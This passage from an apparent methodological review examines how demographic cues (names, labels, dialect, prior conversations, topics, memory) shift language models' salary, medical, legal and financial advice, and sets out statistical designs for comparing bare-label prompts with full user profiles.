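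A ranking can make such differences look broader than they are, because moving parental leave up a woman's list pushes something else down. Ten terms ranked higher for women and 14 for men, but some of the 14 may have ranked lower for women only because other terms moved up. In the open-ended answers, raising one term didn't require lowering another, and equity still tended to come up more for men.

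To find out whether the pattern followed social stereotypes, the researchers asked 500 US adults how strongly each term suggested a breadwinner or a caregiver. The gender differences in the models' rankings correlated with these ratings at 0.71, in the stereotyped direction. This looks like imputation, in which the model responds as if a woman has children to look after and a man has a household to support, but the study's design can't establish that.

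Neither experiment included a full profile, so they can't show whether one would mask the gap. A woman who says she has no children and cares most about equity might get the same advice as a man with the same priorities, or she might get the same list of terms but a lower suggested salary.

### Do different cues give the same result?

Born and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with two kinds of cue, which is a mild test of convergent validity. A measurement has convergent validity if different ways of measuring the same thing agree. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who set out the idea in 1959, added that measures of the same thing should agree with each other more than with measures of something else. In an audit, a typically Black name and the statement "I am Black" should therefore change a model's advice in similar ways, and their effects should resemble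 each other more than the effect of a Black name resembles that of a White name.

Tonneau and colleagues tested this in January 2026 with 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race and gender with a first name, an explicit label or an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the relevant group. For race, they also translated the request into African American Vernacular English. They took names from three published lists and conversations from two datasets, so they could check whether the source affected the results. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

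The researchers measured how each cue shifted answers from those given with no cue, then correlated the shifts between cues. Different lists of names for the same racial group produced almost identical shifts (correlation 0.99), although the lists had few names in common. Shifts from names and explicit labels were fairly similar (0.84). Shifts from earlier conversations were less similar to those from other cues (about 0.70), and shifts from dialect were the least similar (0.49).

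Even these correlations are probably too high, because every shift is measured from the same no-cue answers, and a chance high or low among those answers affects all the shifts at once. The results clearly failed Campbell and Fiske's second requirement, as the way the prompt signalled race mattered more than which race it signalled. Shifts for the same racial group under different types of cue correlated at only 0.66 on average, far below the 0.98 for Black and White cues of the same type.

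The direction of the gap between groups often depended on the cue. For race, in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count was also eight for gender. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, for example, the rate of favourable answers for Black users ranged from 4.1% below the rate for White users to 2.4% above it, depending on the cue. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender.

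Some of these reversals are too small to matter. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries for women that were between 0.1% lower and 0.7% higher than those for men. On a $90,000 salary, that is between $90 less and $630 more. With millions of prompts, even differences this small can be statistically reliable.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), the other study of cue types from January 2026, appears at first to contradict these results. It compared six cues on seven models from 2024 and early 2025. Four of the cues were a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the user's message or the system prompt (a developer's background instructions to the model). The other two were earlier conversations, written by a real person or generated by a language model. Each simulated user had a single attribute, which was a gender, a race or an age. The 1,666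 questions included requests for medical, legal and salary advice, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute.

Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, not the shifts from a no-cue answer, and found correlations between cues of 0.91 to 0.96, much higher than those of Tonneau and colleagues. But a well-paid job gets a high salary recommendation whatever the cue, so the answers would correlate strongly even if the cues had nothing in common.

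The gaps between groups agreed much less. Eight tasks and three attributes gave 24 comparisons for each cue. Significant gaps appeared in 20 of them when the user stated the attribute in the message, in nine when the cue was a real conversation, and in only one when it was a name in the system prompt. Two examples show how much the conclusion can depend on the cue:

- **A gap that vanished:** Models advised Black users to seek medical care 8.9 percentage points more often than White users when the users stated their race in the message. With real conversations the gap was 1.3 points, and with names it was practically zero.
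- **A gap that changed direction:** In the Reddit disputes, the models agreed with the forum's verdict 4.0 points more often for users who said they were White than for users who said they were Black. When the cue was a real conversation, they agreed 1.2 points less often for White users.

Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may take an unprompted "I am Black" as a sign that the user wants the answer to reflect their race. An audit that relies on such statements could then overestimate the gap for people who never make them. The gaps are still real for people whose prompts contain the cue, but the disagreement undermines generalizing from one cue to how a model treats Black users.

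Both studies also used salary questions that state the job, the degree and the applicant's experience, and both found small gender gaps in salary advice. Even with an explicit statement in the message, the gap in the six-cue study was $835 in men's favour and not statistically significant. Born and colleagues found much larger gaps using prompts with much less detail. We would expect this if a fuller profile masks the effect of gender, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models, jobs and wording all differ.

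### What a cue carries besides the group

One reason for the disagreement is that models recognise some cues more easily than others. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the race of users whose prompts contained a Black cue, it answered "Black" for 99% of explicit labels, 9% to 36% of names (depending on the list), 10% of prompts in dialect and well under 1% of earlier conversations. Such guesses are an imperfect measure of what a model has inferred, but the differences between cues are too large to ignore. A small gap in advice between typically Black and typically White names is therefore weak evidence that a model treats the two groups alike, since it may not have connected most of the names with a group.

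A cue can also affect advice when the model shows no sign of inferring race. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user writing in African American Vernacular English was Black, but it recommended salaries 8% lower for requests in that dialect than for the same requests in standard English. It may have been responding to grammar that it associates with informal writing. A Black user who writes this way gets the lower figure whatever the reason, and a developer probably couldn't fix the problem by training the model to ignore statements about race.

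Earlier conversations add even more. They made the prompts several times longer, raised their reading level by about five school grades, and introduced subjects of their own. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tested how much the subject matters. They added the same advice questions to the end of 34,532 real conversations whose human participants had reported their own demographics, then gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B.

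Gaps between demographic groups were small. Where salary advice differed significantly, the two groups furthest apart differed by $342 on average and $883 at most. Individual conversations could change the recommended salary by as much as $20,000. The models probably could not identify most of the groups. When the researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, to guess the users' demographics, gender and English proficiency were the only attributes it guessed more accurately than if it had always named the most common group.

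The topic of the conversation was generally the best predictor of the advice. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or looking for a job. Users who had discussed their pets were more likely to get advice to see a doctor. For one of the two datasets, the researchers also compared pairs of users directly. These were the average differences in the salaries that Gemma recommended to the two users:

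| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic increases the difference by $173 to $194, and changing the group increases it by $4 to $25. Most of the difference remains when both stay the same, so other features of the conversation must matter too. The dataset's topic categories are broad (there are only 22), which may understate the effect of topic.

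A topic can work as a demographic cue because groups talk about different things. For example, younger people discuss job searches more often, which helps to explain why models recommend slightly lower salaries to them. But topics account for only a modest part of the group differences, since including them in the statistical analysis reduced the apparent influence of demographic attributes by about 15%.

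A topic can affect the advice even when it is poor evidence about the user. In the dataset behind the luxury-travel result, about three-quarters of the conversations began with a question from a fixed list written by the dataset's creators, so a participant who asked about luxury travel was often just following the list. Llama's salary recommendations still rose after such conversations. Two people of the same age, sex and race can therefore get different salary recommendations after asking about different holidays, and no demographic comparison would detect this inequality. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried telling the models not to base their advice on any characteristics of the user, but this helped only with political questions.

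### Comparing the attributes

Users can also signal nationality in different ways, by stating it or through the language they write in. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two other models scored the advice from 1, which favours family and community, to 5, which favours the individual. Adding a sentence such as "I am from India" to an English prompt made the advice less individualist by about 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations. This estimate is rough because each model gave only ten answers without the sentence for comparison.

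A cleaner comparison kept the country sentence and changed the language from English to the country's main language. Claude's advice became 0.14 points less individualist, and Gemini's became 0.14 points more so. Neither result would clearly remain statistically significant after correcting for testing three models, but together they don't support treating language and stated nationality as interchangeable.

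The table gives one result for each attribute. The tasks and units differ, so the order of the rows is not a ranking.

| Attribute | Study | Prompt type | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | Adamczyk and colleagues | Label only, school counselling | Affluent students 0.98 points above low-income students on a four-point scale |
| Gender | Born and colleagues | Explicit label with age and occupation, salary advice | Men $2,408 above women |
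| Race | Weeber and colleagues | Explicit label with symptoms, medical advice | Black users 8.9 percentage points more likely than White users to get advice to seek care |
| Age | Weeber and colleagues | Explicit label with job details, salary advice | Users aged 55 or over $7,849 above those aged 18 to 34 |
| Nationality | Jeripity Venkata | Country sentence with a personal dilemma | Advice 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations less individualist |

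Attributes can be meaningfully ranked only within a study that asked the same models the same questions for every attribute. Weeber and colleagues did this for age, race and gender. The next table shows the largest gap between any two groups when users stated the attribute in their message. Gaps are in percentage points for every task except salary.

| Task | Age | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
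| Salary to request | $7,849 | $1,611 | $835 (not significant) |
| Advice to seek medical care | 13.1 | 8.9 | 5.8 |
| Favourable legal advice | 0.4 (not significant) | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Eligibility for government benefits | 3.9 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| Agreement with the forum on who was at fault | 1.3 | 4.0 | 7.1 |

Each attribute produces the largest gap in at least one task, so none matters most in all of them. The ranking also depends on which groups the researchers include. Gender produces the largest gap for benefits and disputes only because the models treated non-binary users differently from men. If the comparison included only men and women, the gender gaps would be 2.4 points for benefits and 3.0 for disputes, and gender would not produce the largest gap in any of the five tasks.

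The age gap in salaries is hard to explain because the questions included the person's professional experience, often as a number of years. The researchers suggest that models assume older people have more experience, which would be reasonable if the questions had left it out. The models may have given this information too little weight, or they may have inferred something else from age, such as seniority or a higher previous salary.

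Kitahara and Yamaguchi's recruitment study of September 2026 compared race and gender using prompts with little other information. A model playing the recruiter saw a job advertisement, a gender or race label, and a note that the candidate was looking for work and that there was no other background. When models played job seekers with both a race and a gender, race affected their interest in the "cultural fit" advertisements much more than gender did. However, the researchers had chosen the wording of those advertisements for its racial associations, which made a larger effect of race more likely. They point out that advertisements with gendered wording might produce a different result.

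Another version of the job-seeker prompt gave the race as "not specified". In that version, interest on the ten-point scale fell by 0.73 points when the wording changed from inclusive to "cultural fit". The drop was 0.68 with a White label, 1.08 with an Asian American label, 1.25 with a Hispanic label and 1.60 with a Black label. The White label gave almost the same result as "not specified", much as the film recommendations for "an American" resembled those for a user with no stated attributes. This control still mentions race, so it may not behave quite like a prompt that leaves race out.

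In the recruiter task, Mistral 7B scored non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones for the "cultural fit" advertisements, although the six models together showed almost no gap between Black and White candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi expect such minimal profiles to produce larger gaps than full résumés would. That seems likely, but they did not test it.

Two experiments in other fields also allow the effects of different attributes to be compared. In school counselling, class labels alone changed scores about twice as much as race and gender labels combined. In the financial prompts that people wrote themselves, a gender label changed the recommended share of equities, but race labels had no detectable effect. The most influential attribute may therefore vary with the kind of advice, and may have little effect outside its own field.

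### What a single cue can identify

Testing a prompt with a single demographic cue can show that a particular phrase changes the advice, but not which part of the phrase's meaning the model responded to. The result is still useful because some users write that phrase and little else.

A single word for a migrant can suggest several attributes at once. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* asked four models, now old, what salary a user should request for jobs in Denver. Each prompt gave one fact about the user, either sex, ethnicity or migrant type. Of 400 comparisons between two such users, 111 showed a significant difference. "Expatriates" tended to get higher figures than other migrants, and "refugees" mostly got lower ones. The same engineer from Nairobi could truthfully use more than one of these words, but "expatriate" suggests a professional posting, while "refugee" suggests a forced move and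 perhaps an interrupted career. The salary gap could come from assumptions about class, education, bargaining power or legal status, and repeating the prompt can't separate these because the same word can suggest all of them.

Even plain labels such as "man" and "woman" carry implications. If models recommend parental leave to women because they assume that women have children to look after, part of the apparent gender effect is an effect of assumed parenthood. Adding "I have no children" to both prompts would test this. But that sentence has its own implications, which may differ by gender. A model might treat it as a sign of ambition in a woman and as an irrelevant detail in a man. Researchers can remove particular implications this way, but they can't remove all of them, because a language model learns the word "woman" only from what people write about women.

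Testing several cues isn't enough to separate the effect of race from the effects of the cues themselves. Suppose that a typically Black name lowers a recommended salary by $900, an explicit statement of race lowers it by $300 and dialect lowers it by $6,000. Each gap could be the sum of a shared effect of race and an effect specific to the cue. The shared effect might be $300, with the name adding an assumption about social class and the dialect adding a penalty for informality. It could also be zero, with the explicit statement contributing $300 of its own. The three gaps can't determine four unknowns, which are the shared effect and one specific effect for each cue. Averaging the gaps doesn't help either, because the average of $2,400 is far from the gap for any of the three cues.

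Testing several cues is still better than testing one, because it shows how much a conclusion depends on the choice of cue. If the gap has the same sign for names, statements and conversations, an explanation that applies only to names becomes less likely. If the signs differ, as they often did for Tonneau and colleagues, it is most precise to describe each result by its cue, for example as a gap between typically Black and typically White first names rather than a racial gap.

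## How should the two kinds of prompt be compared?

The most reliable way to compare a prompt with one demographic cue to a full profile is to start with the cue, add one fact at a time until the profile is complete, and measure the gap between groups at each step. Every prompt has to go to the same models and make the same request, and the outcomes have to be measured on the same scale. Otherwise a change in the gap could come from a difference in the model, request or scale rather than from the added facts.

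For the question about how much to put into shares, the researcher would send:

1. The control prompt.
2. Each attribute alone. One pair of prompts adds "I am a woman" or "I am a man", other prompts add a race or an age, and none combines them.
3. The attribute with one decision-relevant fact, such as risk tolerance. Separate versions give the time horizon, income or savings instead.
4. The attribute with two facts, then three, and so on.
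5. The full profile, again under each label.

Each set of facts also needs a version without a demographic label. If a stated risk tolerance closes the gap, the unlabelled version shows whether the advice for women rose, the advice for men fell, or both changed. The comparison is also worth repeating with a second kind of cue, because names and explicit statements can produce gaps in opposite directions.

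The researcher should send the prompts in mixed order over the same few days, since a provider can change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a test of ChatGPT-5 that was repeated two months later under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The same paper recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples from an unchanged model. Here, the researcher would send the man's prompts twice and treat the second batch as another group. A clear gap between the batches would mean something is wrong with the procedure.

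### The order of the facts and the choice of profiles

A fact's apparent effect depends on which facts were added before it. Suppose the gap is 1.8 points with a bare label, 0.9 with risk tolerance added, 1.2 with savings added and 0.8 with both. If risk tolerance is added first, it seems to remove 0.9 points and savings only 0.1. If savings are added first, they seem to remove 0.6 and risk tolerance 0.4. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.65 points for risk tolerance and 0.35 for savings, which add up to the total reduction of 1.0. Four facts can be added in 24 orders but form only 16 combinations, so a researcher can test every combination. With eight facts, a random selection of orders is more practical. The researcher should also shuffle the facts within the prompt, because a model may give more weight to whatever comes first or last.

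Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues used a similar stepwise design in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*. They added one, three or five facts about the user to health and finance questions, with five phrasings of each combination, and had another model rate how safe the advice was for that user. They added the facts in two orders, one starting with those that professionals considered most relevant and the other with those that users said they would be most likely to mention. The order made no significant difference, but the two orders were too similar for a strong test. On average, they shared 4.5 of their first five facts for health and 3.75 for finance.

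Full profiles should combine facts realistically. If a researcher picks each fact independently, some clients will be 22-year-olds with grown-up children and $2 million in savings. A model may respond oddly to such clients, and the resulting gap between men and women would be a poor guide to the advice that ordinary clients get. Researchers can avoid this by drawing whole profiles from survey records. They should then test each profile once labelled as a man and once as a woman, whoever it originally described, so that both groups have identical facts. Some profiles, such as those with a long career break, will still be more typical of one group, and it makes sense to report their gaps separately.

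Realistic detail can make it harder to isolate the effect of one attribute. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) first compared advantaged and disadvantaged versions of 30 users, such as a Stanford professor and an adjunct at a regional university. The two versions differed in too many ways to isolate the demographic effects. The researchers then built 81 simpler profiles from every combination of three genders, three age groups, three religions and three ethnicities. An audit can use both combinations like these to separate the effects of the attributes and survey-based profiles to estimate the gap for typical users.

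### The test on the difference between gaps

The two kinds of prompt should be compared by testing D, the bare-label gap minus the full-profile gap. The most common error is to say that a full profile hides or removes a gap because the gap is statistically significant with the bare label but not with the profile. Gelman and Stern (2006) warn against this reasoning in general in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*.

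If answers have a standard deviation of σ and each of the four cells (two groups, two prompt types) contains n independent answers, the standard errors are:

standard error of one gap = √(2σ²/n)

standard error of D = √(4σ²/n)

Suppose σ is 10 percentage points, n is 484, and the gap falls from 1.8 points to 0.9. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if its z-score, the estimate divided by its standard error, exceeds 1.96.

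| | Estimate | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with the bare label | 1.8 | 0.64 | 2.80 | 0.005 |
| Gap with the full profile | 0.9 | 0.64 | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| Difference between the gaps | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The first gap is highly significant and the second is not, but there is no good evidence that they differ. The 95% interval for the fall in the gap runs from −0.9 to 2.7 points, so the full profile could have widened the gap or reversed it. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, makes the same point about two identical experiments with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Their z-scores differ by only 1.53, and the standard error of that difference is √2, so the z-score for the difference is about 1.1.

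The error would be common in practice. If the true gap were 1.8 points with both prompts, each test in this example would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The bare-label gap would be significant and the full-profile gap would not in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of audits. In each of those audits, the auditors could report a hidden bias even though the full profile had not changed the true gap.

### How many answers the test needs

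For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of δ with a two-sided 5% test, the number of answers per group is:

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

With σ = 10 and δ = 1.8, this gives 2 × 100 × 7.84 / 3.24, or about 484. To detect a difference of Δ between two gaps, the number in each of the four cells is:

n = 4σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

If the gap falls from 1.8 to 0.9, Δ is 0.9 and each cell needs 4 × 100 × 7.84 / 0.81, or about 3,900 answers. The whole comparison needs about 15,500, compared with 968 for detecting the original gap. The total is larger because halving the difference quadruples the number of answers needed per cell, comparing four averages instead of two doubles that number, and there are twice as many cells.

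Matching can reduce these numbers. If the same 1,000 cases appear in all four cells, the researcher can calculate D for each case and average the results, which removes the variation caused by some cases calling for more shares than others. When answers to the same case correlate at 0.5 across the cells, the required number falls by half, to about 1,900 cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends such paired comparisons for tests of language models.

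These formulas count independent cases, and repeated answers to one prompt are not independent. They show how consistently the model responds to that prompt but can't show how it responds to other investors. If each of n cases gets K answers, the variance of the average is:

(variance between cases + variance within cases / K) / n

Suppose the total variance is 100, with 64 between cases and 36 within them. With 50 cases and 20 answers to each, the variance of the average is (64 + 36/20)/50 = 1.32, so the standard error is 1.15 points. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would give 0.32, which is far too small. The average is only as precise as one from about 76 independent answers, and even unlimited repetition would reduce the standard error only to 1.13. In a matched comparison, the variation in D between cases matters instead, but repeating the same few cases still has limited benefit.

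The problem also occurs in real data. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Paraphrases of one request should also be grouped, so *A Calibrated Instrument* treats each question, rather than each of its six paraphrases, as the independent unit. Fang and colleagues used a statistical model that gives every question its own baseline. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies these long-established methods to model comparisons, so there is little practical reason to skip the correction.

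Testing many gaps also produces false positives. Five attributes, six levels of detail and four models give 120 tests, of which about six would be significant by chance at the 5% level if the labels had no effect. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, limits the chance of even one false finding by dividing 5% by the number of tests, so it would require a p-value below 0.0004. Detecting the fall from 1.8 to 0.9 would then take about 9,400 answers per cell. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less demanding because it limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. A researcher can also name a few main comparisons in advance, such as the bare label against the full profile for each attribute, and present the rest as exploratory.

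### Showing that no meaningful gap remains

A significant fall shows that a profile shrinks the gap. The claim that it removes the gap needs an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Before collecting any answers, the researcher decides how large a gap would be too small to matter, such as one percentage point in either direction. For someone investing $40,000, that is $400 more or less in shares. The researcher can claim equivalence at the 5% level if the 90% interval for the remaining gap lies entirely between −1 and +1. (The interval is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided 5% tests, one for each limit.)

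With 484 answers per group, the interval extends 1.06 points either side of the estimate, so even a measured gap of zero would fail a test with a one-point margin. If the true gap is zero, about 1,700 answers per group are needed for an 80% chance of passing. A half-point margin would need four times as many, so a researcher may be tempted to choose a wider one after seeing the data. If the test fails, the researcher should report the largest gap consistent with the data.

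### Threats to the comparison

The researcher can avoid ceiling effects by running a small trial of the unlabelled prompts and picking cases where the answers stay near the middle of the scale, both with and without the full set of facts. The choice should never depend on the size of the gaps, because cases picked for an unusually large gap will tend to show a smaller one when retested, by chance alone.

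Forced-choice answers are a particular problem for bare prompts, because a model that would normally ask about risk tolerance has to give a single number without that information. Researchers can address this by accepting "I need more information" as an answer, counting it separately for each group, and running an open-ended version alongside. Switching off a model's randomness can also distort its choices, and Miller advises against it unless that is the setting under study. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time for men and 55% for women on the same case, always picking its likeliest answer raises both figures to 100% and hides the gap. If the figures are 51% and 49%, they become 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

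Bare prompts can also be unrealistic, since few people state their gender and then ask an unrelated question. Researchers can check whether this matters by inserting the same label into requests that real users wrote and comparing the resulting gaps in advice with those from bare prompts.

Added facts sometimes carry a second demographic cue. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) removed explicit demographic statements from people's ChatGPT histories and asked Llama 3.3 70B to guess each writer's gender. It identified 89% of the men correctly but only half of the women, partly because it associated technical subjects with men. Adding "I work in software" to a profile with a woman's name could therefore weaken the name's signal. To check for this, a researcher can remove the original cue and have the model guess the group from the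 remaining facts. If one fact changes the guess, the researcher can try a less gendered alternative, or vary that fact separately and report the gap between groups for each version. Some facts, such as income, are too important to leave out, so the problem can't be fully solved.

The longer prompts may also differ from the shorter ones in more than the added fact, as they did in the Indian audit that compared personas of different ages. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes a similar problem with advice on quitting smoking. Models gave fewer facts to self-described experts than to novices, but the experts also had different occupations and smoking histories, so expertise may not have been the cause. To guard against this, researchers can create every longer prompt by inserting one sentence into a shorter one. A program can then delete the sentence and check that the original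 prompt remains.

### What people disclose when they ask for advice

Zaman and Garimella classified 1.24 million ChatGPT messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of them. By their figures, about 8.7% of all messages revealed something about the user's job or education and 2.0% something about wealth or salary, but only 0.5% revealed an age and 0.1% a gender. The age and gender figures may be too low because each message counted towards only one category, so a message containing "as a single mother" could have been counted under family life. Even so, people seem to reveal facts about their lives much more often than they state a demographic label.

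Disclosure also depends on the subject. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, studied the histories of 300 frequent users in the United States and Europe. Personal data appeared in 35% of all conversations and 51% of those about health, but in only about a fifth of individual exchanges where the user treated ChatGPT as an adviser. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 29% of people who use chatbots for health are very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with them, while 26% are not too or not at all comfortable.

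People may also leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter. In a small experiment reported in *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other students read about real civil cases and then wrote requests for legal advice from memory. The requests were of similar length, but the law students included 86.6% of the key details and the others 68.1%. Kempermann and colleagues' participants chose mostly relevant facts, but they were ranking a ready-made list, which is easier than thinking of facts unprompted.

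Chatbots could ask for the missing facts but rarely do in the available records. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (Baek, Lee and Shin, 2026) examined 16,447 opening requests for advice, excluding health, from public collections of chatbot conversations. In the main collection, about a quarter of these requests set out detailed requirements, while 16% were long but contained little useful information. Across all the collections, the chatbots asked a clarifying question in 8% of replies to long, uninformative requests and in 12% of replies to short, vague ones that described the user's situation. Many of the conversations involved older models, so current chatbots may ask more often.

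Users may supply the facts later. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) describes people who ask for a diagnosis or treatment and mention their medical history only afterwards. An audit could imitate this by spreading the same facts over several messages and recording the advice after each. If the first answer reflects an assumption about the user's group, the model might not fully correct it after receiving the later facts.

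Chat memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next, can add a partial profile to a request that contains no personal details. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being explicitly asked to. Only 28% of the entries contained personal data as defined by European law, but 91% of participants had at least one such entry, and 63% had a name stored. A person who asks only "How much should I put into shares?" may therefore have already given the model a clue to their gender and several facts about their life.

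Stored details can affect answers even when they are irrelevant. Fang and colleagues put user profiles into the background instructions of 15 models that are now fairly old, then gave the models a test about other people's emotions. The profiles significantly changed the scores of 11 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 90.9% right without a profile, 80.1% with advantaged profiles and 77.4% with disadvantaged ones. A stepwise audit should therefore include a version that puts the label and facts in memory and only the request in the user's message.

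A request with a few relevant facts, some indirect clues to the user's group and no explicit label is closest to ordinary use. The prompts that people wrote for the financial survey by Choukhmane and colleagues were much like this. A full profile is more like a form that a bank requires customers to fill in. A prompt with only a demographic label is the least typical of the three, but it is still useful for finding the assumptions in a model's advice.

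Weighting each stepwise result by how often people supply those facts can give an estimate for ordinary users. Suppose the gap is 1.8 points when users don't mention risk and 0.5 when they do. If 40% mention it, roughly the share in that survey, the average gap is 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.28 points.
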